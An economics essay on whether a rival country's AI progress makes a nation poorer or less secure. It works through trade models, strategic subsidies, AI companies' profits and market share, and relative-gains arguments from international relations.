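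Hsieh and Ossa also separated the two effects by modelling a hypothetical China and United States of equal size, with Chinese productivity rising by 10 per cent in one of two industries. American income rose by 0.8 per cent if China was already a net exporter in that industry, and fell by 0.2 per cent if China was a net importer. The loss is smaller than the gain because each country makes its own varieties of a product, and consumers benefit when any of them gets cheaper. AI models also differ from one another, so the same benefit should reduce any loss from another country's progress in AI.

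Samuelson feared a future in which China caught up in the industries where it was weakest. In *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (2013), di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang simulated that future for 75 countries and 19 manufacturing industries. In one scenario, productivity grew by 14 per cent in every Chinese industry. In the other, average productivity grew by the same amount, but the weak industries caught up with the strong ones. The other 74 countries gained an average of 0.01 per cent when growth was even and 0.42 per cent when the weak industries caught up. The United States and most other rich countries also did better when China became more like them, which is the opposite of what Samuelson's example suggests.

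The difference comes from what the rest of the world was good at making. China and many other countries were already good at making clothes, so further improvement by China added little. Few countries were good at making computers and office machinery, so buyers everywhere gained when China improved at those. If there were only two countries, a rival that became more like you would take away your reason to trade, but with many countries, the effect also depends on what the others sell.

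This result should reassure most countries about AI, but the United States less so. Frontier models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, so the market for them is closer to Samuelson's two-country world than the market for computers was. A Chinese advance in AI would therefore greatly benefit countries that only buy the technology, while the United States, as the main incumbent seller, would be the most likely to lose.

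Some countries lost from China's arrival in world trade. Di Giovanni and colleagues compared the world as it was with one in which China did not trade, and found that nine of the 75 countries were worse off with China trading. Honduras lost 0.27 per cent and El Salvador 0.21 per cent. All nine had large textile and clothing industries, so they sold the same goods as China.

A country can also fall behind while becoming better off. Kleinman, Liu and Redding, in *Productivity growth in one country affects the relative income and welfare*, examined more than 140 countries from 1970 to 2012 and found that Chinese productivity growth increasingly reduced American income relative to that of other rich countries. But the same growth increasingly raised American welfare once they counted the lower cost of living.

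None of these estimates captures the experience of American factory towns. Hsieh and Ossa assume that the number of people working never changes, so their model cannot show unemployment. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, looked for unemployment by comparing American local labour markets that had started with different industries, between 1990 and 2007. According to Hsieh and Ossa's summary, places that faced more competition from Chinese imports had higher unemployment, fewer people in the labour force and lower wages. Autor and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment in those years to this competition.

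These are losses within a country, and they can't be added up into a national loss because the method compares harder-hit places with others. Any benefit that reached all of them equally, such as cheaper televisions, drops out. But a gain for the country as a whole does little for someone who has lost a job. Samuelson pointed out that economists like to say the winners could compensate the losers, but seldom check whether anyone has done it. A rival's AI could put people who write software or answer customers' calls out of work, even if their country gained overall. AI made at home could do so too, so the problem would come from AI in general more than from losing a race.

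### When slowing a rival would pay

In Samuelson's example, Foreign's inventions arrive by luck. But if governments can influence what foreigners invent, Home would give up a good deal to stop Foreign from going from 2 X to 8 X.

Bai, Jin and Lu, in *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy*, asked what a selfish government would do about this. In their model, people choose between making goods and doing research. Researchers look for better ways to make particular goods, and profit when people buy those goods. A tariff on foreign chips reduces the foreign chipmaker's sales. This makes chip research less profitable abroad, so some foreign researchers move to other work.

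Home's best policy is to steer foreign research away from the goods Home exports and towards the goods it imports. It does this by setting higher tariffs in the industries where it is a larger net exporter. If technology were fixed, the same tariff for every industry would be enough. Home also has a reason to subsidise its own research for a time, even if its companies already do the right amount, because its progress changes wages and interest rates abroad and leads foreigners to produce more and invent less. A government needs this subsidy only if it cannot commit to its future trade policy, and governments usually cannot.

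Semiconductors are the paper's example. If the United States and China were alone in the world, only one of them could be a net exporter of chips, and only that one would want to discourage the other. When both sell chips to third countries, each wants to raise tariffs on the other's chips. Each would also tax textiles from elsewhere, hoping to draw the rival's researchers into textiles. If world demand for chips grows, both sets of tariffs go up. Countries can therefore have an economic reason for technological rivalry without misunderstanding trade or fearing war, and the same reasoning would apply to AI.

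But this works only if the country is large enough to affect world prices, which rules out most of those now worrying about AI, and if its rival does not retaliate. In the main version of the model, Foreign does nothing in return. When Bai and colleagues let Foreign retaliate, both countries end up worse off. In *The Economics of Tariffs*, Ossa and Redding (2026) likewise conclude that if every large country tries to improve its terms of trade, all of them can end up poorer than if they had cooperated.

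A tariff also works only on a rival that needs your customers. Chinese AI companies have a very large home market, and some give their models away for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to tax. A government that wanted to slow them would have to restrict what they can buy instead.

Slowing a rival also means giving up whatever you would have learned or bought from it. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion*, added learning between countries to the theory. A country may then want to subsidise imports from countries it can learn from, and even to make its exports cheaper for a foreign country if they help that country improve at something useful. *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* compares two responses to the foreign competition that America faced around 1980. The research tax credit of 1981 produced large gains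 in the long run. Higher tariffs would have helped only in the very short run, and only if nobody retaliated.

### Who sells what AI makes cheap

To apply this to AI, we need to know which exports it will make cheaper. In *AI Meets Trade*, a study from the OECD and Harvard, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that AI can do the most in finance, information technology, professional and technical services, publishing and broadcasting, and telecommunications. These five industries supply about three-quarters of Luxembourg's exports, about 40 per cent of Britain's, Ireland's and Israel's, and nearly 30 per cent of India's. Export prices would also fall relatively far in the United States. China relies more on manufacturing, which current AI affects less.

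A Chinese advance in AI would lower the price of services that Americans sell, as in Samuelson's harmful case. An American advance would mostly lower the price of services that China buys or makes for itself, and would compete less with China's exports. On economic grounds alone, America therefore has more reason to fear Chinese AI than China has to fear American AI, and India has reason to fear both.

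The American loss would still be limited. Suppose a third of American exports are services of this kind, and Chinese AI lowers their price by 20 per cent while American costs stay the same. Because exports are about a tenth of output, the country would lose purchasing power equal to about 0.7 per cent of its output, before counting what it saved by buying cheaper services from China. That is much smaller than most forecasts of America's gains from using AI itself.

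The assumption that American costs stay the same is also doubtful, because people can copy or buy a foreign technology. In the two-good example, Home's income fell from 100 to 50 when Foreign learned to make 8 X per worker. If Home copies the method badly and raises its own output only from 2 X per worker to 4, its income returns to 100. If it copies the method perfectly, its income rises to 200, twice what it was before Foreign's invention. Home could also rent the method, handing over half of its output of X as a fee, and be no worse off than at the start. How much the owner of an AI model can charge depends on competition between sellers.

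Filippucci and colleagues ran a similar test on real economies, with a model of 76 countries and 45 industries. In their central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person in OECD countries over the next decade. Luxembourg's export prices fall by about 7.5 per cent, yet it is among the biggest winners because it uses AI to produce more. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gains in Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe.

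They then assumed, for each country in turn, that it alone did not adopt AI. Such a country still buys cheaper imports but earns less from its exports, so it gains only moderately overall. Countries that specialise in finance or software lose the most competitiveness. This is the closest the study comes to testing the income premise, but the export losses come from not using AI, regardless of which country invented it. If every country adopted AI as fast as the United States, even those that gain least would see productivity growth rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year, instead of about 0.1.

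In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund reached similar results by a different method. They expected AI to raise world output by between 1.3 and nearly 4 per cent over a decade. The United States gained most, between 1.9 and 5.6 per cent, China was near the middle, and poor countries gained perhaps half as much as rich ones. When the researchers limited access to AI technology, the American gain rose to more than three times that of the poorest countries. A country that depends on foreign AI therefore has more to fear from losing access to it than from another country being ahead.

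Trade in these services may also become much larger. In every scenario in the World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025*, AI raises world trade by between 34 and 37 per cent by 2040, according to a summary by eTrade for all. The scenarios differ in how far poorer economies catch up in technology. As countries trade more, a rival's progress will affect them more, whether it helps or harms them.

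All these forecasts probably understate AI's economic effects. Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI makes people 30 per cent more productive at the tasks it can help with, a figure from experiments with early assistants, and their trade data are from 2019. They also leave out the profits of companies that sell AI, because they assume competition will pass the benefits on to users. The scenarios also exclude the accelerating growth that some economists expect if machines come to match people at all mental work. Larger effects would increase the potential losses for a country that sells these services and cannot get the technology, but they would also increase the gains for everyone who can get it.

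## Who keeps the profits from AI, and whether market share makes a nation rich

Most forecasts of AI's effect on trade leave out the profits of the companies that sell it, yet White House advisers have defined winning the AI race by those companies' market share. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) reports that David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, told an audience in Pittsburgh that America would have won if its companies held, say, 80 per cent of the world market in five years. If Huawei, a Chinese technology company, held that share instead, he said, "we did something very, very wrong". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* quotes Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks, as saying that "the metric is market share". Krishnan meant a share of the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications,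 and wanted it for both economic dominance and national security.

A large market share might give America leverage over its customers, which would support the strategic case, but it supports the commercial case only if it makes Americans richer.

### From sales to income

Suppose an American company sells $100 of AI services to a customer in Brazil and spends the whole $100 on chips, electricity, staff and a normal return for its investors. The company has gained market share, but Americans are hardly better off, because the same people and capital could have earned about as much doing something else. If those costs come to only $75, the other $25 is the part of the sale that raises national income. This is *rent*, the profit above what it takes to keep capital and labour in an activity.

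America gains from the extra $25 only if the customer is foreign, because when an American hospital pays it, the company's shareholders gain only what the hospital loses. The shareholders also have to be American. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, lists government funds from Singapore and Qatar among the company's backers, and those funds will collect part of any rent Anthropic earns.

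Krishnan suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That would make market share an even worse guide to income. By Sacra's figures, a token from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model costs five times as much as one from its Sonnet 5.5, but the two would count equally. It is also unclear which country a token should count toward. The American company Fireworks lets customers run Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, on servers in the United States. Washington could count those tokens as American because of the servers or as Chinese because of the model.

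### How a subsidy can capture an industry

Economists have a theory in which winning a market makes a country richer at another's expense. James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed this theory, known as *strategic trade policy*, in the early 1980s. It applies to industries with so few producers that they earn rent, meaning profit above what they would earn under full competition. A government can try to shift that rent from a foreign company to one of its own.

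Krugman explained the idea in 1987 with a game between Boeing and Airbus. Each company must decide whether to build a new airliner, and the market is too small for both.

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | Each loses 5 | Boeing earns 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Airbus earns 100, Boeing 0 | Both earn 0 |

If Boeing has a head start, Airbus stays out, because it would lose 5 by entering. But if European governments promise Airbus 10 if it produces, Airbus will earn 5 if Boeing stays and 110 if Boeing leaves, so it produces either way. Knowing this, Boeing leaves, because it would lose 5 by staying. Europe has spent 10 and Airbus has earned 110, so Europe's net gain is 100, the same amount America has lost.

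In this game Sacks's measure works perfectly, because the company with the whole market earns the whole rent. But two companies often share a market, and Brander and Spencer studied that case in their 1985 article *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*. In their model, one company from each of two countries sells to buyers in a third, and each company decides how much to produce.

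Suppose the price is 120 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 30 to make. Without subsidies, each company sells 30 units at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 900. A subsidy to the home company leads it to sell more and its rival to sell less.

| Subsidy per unit | Home company's share | Price | Home profit, minus the subsidy | Foreign profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60 | 900 | 900 |
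| 22.5 | 67% | 52.5 | 1,012.5 | 506 |
| 45 | 80% | 45 | 900 | 225 |
| 90 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The home country does best with two-thirds of the market. At 80 per cent it earns no more than at 50 per cent, although its rival has lost three-quarters of its profit. At 100 per cent it earns nothing, because its taxpayers have paid for a discount to foreign buyers. The best share would be different with other numbers, and a company that wins customers with a better product keeps far more than one that wins them with subsidies. But even in the theory most favourable to intervention, a government that aims for the largest possible share can spend more than it gains.

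Retaliation makes things worse. If Washington also gives Boeing 10, both companies produce, and each country loses 5, counting the subsidy. In the example with shared markets, each government's best reply is a subsidy of 18 per unit. Each country's net profit then falls from 900 to 648, while the buyers pay 48 instead of 60.

Governments also rarely have the information they need. Suppose Europe has misjudged Boeing's costs, and Boeing would earn 5 rather than lose 5 with Airbus in the market. Boeing then stays, and Airbus still loses 5 before its subsidy, so Europe has spent 10 to give its company a profit of 5. A small error about a rival's costs changes the whole result, and for AI a government would have to estimate those costs for models nobody has trained yet.

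Companies that might receive subsidies have a strong incentive to influence the decision, as the University of Toronto economists Goldfarb and Trefler (2017) warned in *AI and International Trade*. A subsidy meant to get a company started can also become permanent. Goldfarb and Trefler note that Europe has subsidised Airbus for more than four decades. In 2016 the World Trade Organization found that about $10 billion of these subsidies, and a comparable amount of subsidies to Boeing, broke its rules. Still, they think the Airbus subsidies forced the American company McDonnell Douglas out of the market and may have been worth their enormous cost to European taxpayers.

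### When AI would fit the theory

Goldfarb and Trefler think another objection is more basic. If anyone can enter an industry, companies will keep entering until the rent is gone, and a subsidy will only attract more of them. Strategic trade policy therefore works only if something keeps newcomers out. For AI, they thought this could be *economies of scale*, the advantages that come with size.

Their example was internet search. A search engine with more users collects more data, which helps it give better answers and attract more users. The effect weakens as the data grow, because the accuracy of a statistical prediction improves only with the square root of the number of observations. But many searches are rare, and Microsoft argued that Google could answer those better because it had seen more of them, even though both companies had data on billions of searches.

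In such an industry, a few companies take most of the world market. If the Chinese government subsidised the search engine Baidu or shut out Google, Baidu would earn more and China would gain, both in absolute terms and relative to the United States. Goldfarb and Trefler add that whether the United States would become poorer in absolute terms depends on the details.

They also require knowledge to stay local. If Canadian discoveries reached American and Chinese companies at once, a Canadian subsidy would help the world without giving Canada an advantage. In their model, each company's productivity depends on the industry's total output, raised to a power between 0 and 1. Suppose the power is 0.1 and one country's industry is twice the size of another's. If companies learn only from others in their own country, those in the larger industry will be about 7 per cent more productive, and that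 industry can capture the world market. If they learn equally from companies everywhere, size gives neither country an advantage.

Goldfarb and Trefler found evidence for both possibilities. Researchers published their methods, but the best of them clustered in a few cities. Google's DeepMind opened its first foreign office in Edmonton, Canada, because one leading researcher lived there. Goldfarb and Trefler also cite Irwin and Klenow, who found that the benefits of a larger memory chip industry in the 1980s were entirely international. That helps explain why losing the memory market did less damage to American chipmakers than experts had predicted.

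### What has happened since

Scale still matters in AI, but mainly because computing power costs so much. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is around 13 times its annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue. Few companies or countries can spend that much.

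The advantage from users' data looks weaker than it did in 2017. Goldstein and Salib (2026, *Minnesota Law Review*) argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most training data.

Customers also don't need to use the same model as their friends. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, made this point in an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?* People joined Facebook because others were already on it, but someone can use Claude while everyone else uses ChatGPT, and can switch between them fairly easily. Furman thinks it "far from certain" that one company will take most of the market, as Google did in search.

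Customers have already moved between AI companies. Sacra reports that businesses often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. But customers can move some work away from a company and still spend more with it. Anthropic's existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, because they were using AI for much more.

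The leading company can lose momentum within months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed this partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on an impressive new model from OpenAI. Growth of 47 per cent in three months is still fast, but it depended on having the model that customers liked best.

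Knowledge doesn't stay local either. Furman expects the United States and China to keep copying from each other. The speed of copying matters a great deal for any military lead, but commercial rent is already limited because buyers have foreign alternatives. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek offer *open-weight* models, which customers can download, adapt and run on computers of their choice. The American company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on one of Moonshot's. Researchers also carry ideas with them when they move between AI companies. Furman contrasts this movement with the period when Silicon Valley employers agreed not to hire one another's staff, in a New York Times essay extracted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026).

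Competition has kept prices down. In the same extract, Furman observes that OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription three years earlier and that many competitors matched it. The price had not changed, although the models were far better. Furman also cites an analysis in which the cost of performance equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, a fall of about 70 per cent a year.

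Companies' accounts are better evidence of the size of rents than falling prices are, because a company whose costs fall as quickly as its prices can keep its margin. Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.38 billion a year earlier, but Rijo reports that it made an operating loss of $567 million, after spending $5 billion on expensive computing rented at short notice and taking a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Sacra puts its operating margin at 15 per cent, excluding donations and the shares it gives its staff. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

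These losses resemble what Goldfarb and Trefler described, with companies spending the rents they hope to earn on competing for them. But the spending also pays for future models, so low profits now could precede high ones later. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of AI companies, predicts that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. It suggests that companies could still avoid this by selling products that businesses find hard to leave. If they succeed, market share will become more valuable because customers will find it harder to switch.

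Mowshowitz sees another route in Anthropic's prospectus. In his reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If each model helped build the next and the knowledge stayed inside the company, AI would meet both of Goldfarb and Trefler's conditions far better than it does today.

### Chips are different

Much of the money that customers pay for AI goes to the companies that supply computing power. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 58 per cent of its revenue. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

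Many of those suppliers depend on Nvidia. American Affairs (2026), in an article on a possible AI bubble, reports that Nvidia sells more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors that run language models. It calls Nvidia's position a "quasi-monopoly" and compares the company to merchants who sold picks and shovels in a gold rush and profited whether or not the miners did. Google makes its own chips and leases some to Anthropic, but a developer can replace an AI model more easily than a supply of advanced processors.

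Market share is therefore a better guide to rent in chips than in models. An American chipmaker can profit even when its customer is a Chinese developer who gives models away. This is a problem for Krishnan's measure, which combines chips and models. Amodei objected that selling chips to China would improve Chinese models, which then compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales took revenue from Huawei and slowed its progress. Both effects could occur at once, in which case selling chips to China would raise America's share of the chip market but lower its share of the model market.

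Axios also found the Trump administration inconsistent for requiring chipmakers to hand over part of their revenue from sales to China, since this leaves them less to invest in staying ahead. The payment makes more sense if the aim is income, because it mostly transfers rent from Nvidia's shareholders to the American government, and foreign shareholders bear some of the cost.

### How much the rent is worth

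Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026. If half of that came from abroad and a quarter of the foreign revenue was rent, a generous share given the margins above, America would gain $10 billion a year, or 0.03 per cent of its $32 trillion economy.

That is only one company, and sales are growing fast. If American companies together sold $300 billion of AI abroad and kept a quarter as rent, the gain would be $75 billion, which is about 0.23 per cent of the economy, or a little over $200 per American. A government might reasonably want that, but it is far smaller than people imply when they talk of winners and losers.

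*Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a forecast that would bring one company to about that level. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, which was helping to sell Anthropic's shares, expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $685 billion in 2030, with nearly $400 billion a year spent on computing. If half the revenue came from abroad and a quarter of that half was rent, the gain would be about $86 billion, or 0.27 per cent of today's economy. The research firm New Constructs was much less optimistic. It valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, while the share offering implied a value of up to $1.4 trillion.

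Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market" exceeded $30 trillion a year, according to *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate shows how far AI's funny numbers have gone* (Nolan, 2026). A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it captured an entire market, so the figure isn't a sales forecast. Anthropic reportedly based it on the value of all the work that AI models could do in fields such as law, accounting and engineering. The total is close to the output of the American economy and about a quarter of the world's.

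If American companies won Sacks's 80 per cent of that market, their sales would be $24 trillion. The United States produces about 27 per cent of world output, so if sales were spread across countries in proportion to output, about $17.5 trillion of them would be abroad.

| American AI sales abroad, per year | Gain if 5% is rent | Gain if 25% is rent |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 0.006% of the economy | 0.03% |
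| $300 billion | 0.05% | 0.23% |
| $3 trillion | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| $17.5 trillion | 2.7% | 13.7% |

In the bottom right corner of the table, market share would make a nation much richer, and losing would matter more than the figure there shows. If Chinese companies held the 80 per cent instead, America would miss out on rent worth 13.7 per cent of its economy and pay China rent worth another 5 per cent. Americans could still be better off than they are today, because they would buy Chinese AI only where it was worth the price. But they would be much poorer than if their own companies had won, and a version of the income premise would be true.

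For that to happen, the price of AI would have to stay close to the wages of the people it replaced. Suppose AI could do $30 trillion of work at a cost of $3 trillion. A single seller might charge nearly the full $30 trillion. Several sellers with similar models would undercut one another until the price was near $3 trillion, and most of the benefit would go to customers. Alex Brunicki, an investor Nolan interviewed, expected this kind of price pressure from specialised models built on cheap open-source systems. The table also divides future rents by the size of today's economy, but if AI did that much extra work, the economy would be larger and the percentages smaller.

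Rents from one technology may help a country win the next. *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the winners of the 1990s boom became the core of America's AI advantage. Microsoft and Amazon built cloud platforms, Google developed the research behind today's language models, and Nvidia supplied the chips. These companies have kept large profits for decades, which is good evidence that leadership in technology can last and spread. It's less clear how much the country's income depended on them. By the article's calculation, the American economy was 14 per cent larger by 2003 than it would have been without the productivity surge that began in the 1990s. That figure measures extra output across the economy, rather than rents from foreign customers.

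### What users gain

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2 per cent of the benefits of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest reached consumers, mostly through lower prices. This is an average across many technologies, and the owners of AI may do better. But even if they kept ten times that share, or 22 per cent, users would receive about three and a half times as much as the owners.

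Some of the lowest forecasts of AI's benefits also exceed the rent from a large export business. *AI’s Economic Winners*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes a 2024 estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. In a $32 trillion economy, that is worth about $210 billion a year, nearly three times the $75 billion of rent from $300 billion of foreign sales. CFR also cites Anthropic's estimate that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for a decade, which would leave output per hour almost a fifth higher.

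A country can have most of these gains without building a frontier model. CFR considers the use of AI "fairly independent" of its development and doubts that the United States and China will necessarily benefit most. It cites a Microsoft report that ranked the United States twenty-fourth by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, helped by fast internet connections and training in digital skills.

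Furman doubts that most users will need the best model. He compares AI companies to carmakers that keep raising their cars' top speed, from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but everyone else can manage with a much slower car. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work", and for some advanced research. He adds that the location of the leading companies affects their market value, and so determines who becomes a millionaire or billionaire by owning part of them.

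Goldfarb and Trefler also worried about who benefits. In their model, strategic trade policy succeeds because it creates large, very profitable companies, so its rewards go mainly to shareholders and star scientists. In a simpler version without economies of scale, keeping out a foreign search engine raises the pay of local AI scientists but can leave other workers and consumers worse off. If the US government defended American market share by keeping cheap Chinese models away from American businesses, those businesses would pay more for AI or use less of it.

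## When a rival's wealth or products become a threat

Krishnan wanted market share for national security as well as for money. A government could accept everything trade economists say about income and still want market share for security, because trade that enriches both sides can leave one of them less safe. A rival may spend part of its new wealth on weapons, or threaten to withhold something its customers have come to need.

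### Gains that a rival could turn into force

In the 1980s, liberal scholars of international relations argued that states could cooperate whenever all of them stood to gain, especially if institutions helped them trust one another. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist of the rival "realist" school, replied in 1988 that this argument overlooked states' fear of one another. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to worry about how strong the others become. According to Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Grieco claimed that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even when it would gain a great deal itself.

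Suppose a deal would give Home 5 and Foreign 8. Home accepts if it cares only about its own income. If it also fears Foreign, it subtracts some fraction *r* of Foreign's gain from its own, so it values the deal at 5 − 8*r*. At *r* = 0.25 that value is 3, and Home still accepts. Once *r* exceeds 5/8 the value is negative, and Home gives up 5 to stop Foreign from getting 8.

Grieco's own formula subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains, which makes the deal worth 5 − 3*k*, so Home refuses when *k* exceeds 5/3. The two formulas always give the same decision if *r* equals *k*/(1 + *k*), so *k* = 5/3 corresponds to *r* = 5/8.

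Lieshout noticed that this formula is weaker than Grieco's verbal claim. If a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner 60, the verbal claim implies that the state will refuse. With *k* at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is still positive, so the state accepts. Fear of a rival's gains therefore makes some unequal deals unattractive, but not all of them.

Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without the deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its partner benefits more. The same reasoning applies to trade when the rival can buy from someone else. If Foreign could get 6 of its 8 from another supplier, Home's refusal would deprive it of only 2. The deal is then worth 5 − 2*r*, and Home should accept even if it fears Foreign a great deal. Much of the dispute over selling American chips to China, including Krishnan's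 argument that the sales take business from Huawei, is about how much China would lose if the United States refused to sell.

### What determines the fear

Grieco treated sensitivity to relative gains as part of what states want, whereas Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) derived it from their circumstances. In Powell's model, states care only about their own welfare, but a state that has pulled ahead may later be able to attack. If the losses from fighting would be low enough to make an attack a real possibility, each state has to watch the gap. If the losses would be too high, the gap is harmless and the states can cooperate. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) credits Powell with showing that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, because the concern with relative gains depends on how dangerous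 a state's surroundings are.

The essay illustrates the danger with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In the essay's version, two players who cooperate lose 1 each per round, and two who cheat lose 5 each. Over three rounds, cooperators lose 3 each and cheaters lose 15 each, which is the usual argument for cooperating. But this argument holds only if both players survive the first round. If one can eliminate the other after that round, the long-run benefits of cooperation no longer protect either player.

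The fear also depends on what the rival gains. The political scientist Joanne Gowa pointed out in 1989 that trade frees resources that a government can put into its armed forces. This is a *security externality*, an effect of trade on military power that private traders do not take into account. When Nvidia sells a chip to China, for example, it has no commercial reason to consider what the Chinese army might do with it.

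One way to estimate *r* is to multiply the share of Foreign's gain that adds to its military power by the harm that each unit of that power does to Home. The harm is greater when war is more likely or when Home must spend more on defense. In an invented example, the same deal, worth 5 to Home and 8 to Foreign, can look very different depending on *r*.

| What Home sells | Relations with Foreign | Share that adds to force | Harm per unit | *r* | Value to Home |
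|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | Calm | 5% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary goods | Hostile | 5% | 1.5 | 0.075 | 4.4 |
| Advanced chips | Calm | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Advanced chips | Hostile | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | −1.0 |
| Advanced chips | Allied | 50% | −0.2 | −0.1 | 5.8 |

Home should refuse only one of these deals. So little of the gain from trading ordinary goods reaches the armed forces that Home should trade them even with an enemy, unless each unit of force would do Home many times more harm. The case for restricting trade is therefore strongest for a short list of products with direct military uses. AI makes that list hard to write, because the same chip can help design a medicine or a missile.

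In the last row, Home gains from Foreign's strength because the two would fight on the same side. Gowa expected states to trade more freely with their allies for this reason, especially when the world is divided into two stable blocs. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, found that earlier studies disagreed about whether allies trade more, and attributed this partly to differences between alliances, only some of which oblige their members to defend each other.

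The United States can't refuse China's own progress the way it can refuse a deal. In the first example of two countries that both grow, A's income rose from 100 to 110 and B's from 100 to 130. A should welcome this as long as *r* is below one-third. Above that, A would be better off by its own reckoning if neither country had progressed. This is the relative-gains version of the security premise, and it can hold even though AI has made A richer.

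### Why other countries dilute the fear

The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases. Suppose there are three equal states, A, B and C, and A makes the deal with B. A falls 3 behind B but moves 5 ahead of C. If A refuses, C may take its place, and A will then be 8 behind B and 5 behind C. So even a state that cared only about its relative position might accept.

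If A fears B and C equally and divides its worry between them, B's gain of 8 counts half as much, and the deal is worth 5 − 4*r* to A. That is positive even when *r* is 1, the value at which a state with a single rival would care only about the gap between its own gain and its rival's.

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993) is an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's model more constructive but thought it left out other reasons for worrying about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

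How well Snidal's argument applies to AI depends largely on whom a country fears. If China is the only state that could fight the United States on equal terms, the existence of Brazil and India does little to reassure American generals. Withholding a product is less effective, though, when other countries can supply it. The argument is weakest for the two countries at the frontier and for products that only one of them, with its allies, can make. It is much stronger for a country such as Brazil, which would gain little security by turning down Chinese AI that its neighbours were free to buy.

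### Whether being first is worth the effort

In *International Primacy* (1993), Robert Jervis asked whether it was still worthwhile for a state to try to be the strongest. Great powers had always competed for position, but Jervis thought they now had less to gain. Nuclear weapons limited their ability to threaten one another, and the leading countries settled most of their disputes through shared institutions and democratic compromise.

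In his reply, *Why International Primacy Matters*, Samuel Huntington (1993) says it is obvious to most people that primacy matters, but concedes that they may have forgotten why. His main reason was that economic activity produces power as well as welfare. He argued that if major wars were becoming less likely, economic strength would do more to decide which states gave orders and which took them. He saw Japan as the chief threat to America's position.

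Japan's growth soon stalled, so nobody learned what a richer Japan would have done. Japan was an American ally that hosted American troops, which made *r* small or even negative. Jervis was probably right that the United States had little to fear from coming second to such a country. But of the conditions that reassured him, only nuclear deterrence clearly applies between the United States and China. They are not allies, they share few institutions that either would trust in a crisis, and China is not a democracy. Primacy can therefore matter more against China than it did against Japan. How much more depends on whether an AI lead could weaken deterrence.

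### From gains to dependence

A rival can gain power from trade without having a larger army. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two ways a country gains power from trade. Through the *supply effect*, which is close to Gowa's externality, trade provides the country with goods that make it stronger in war. Through the *influence effect*, other countries come to depend on trading with it, which gives it power over them because it can stop trading.

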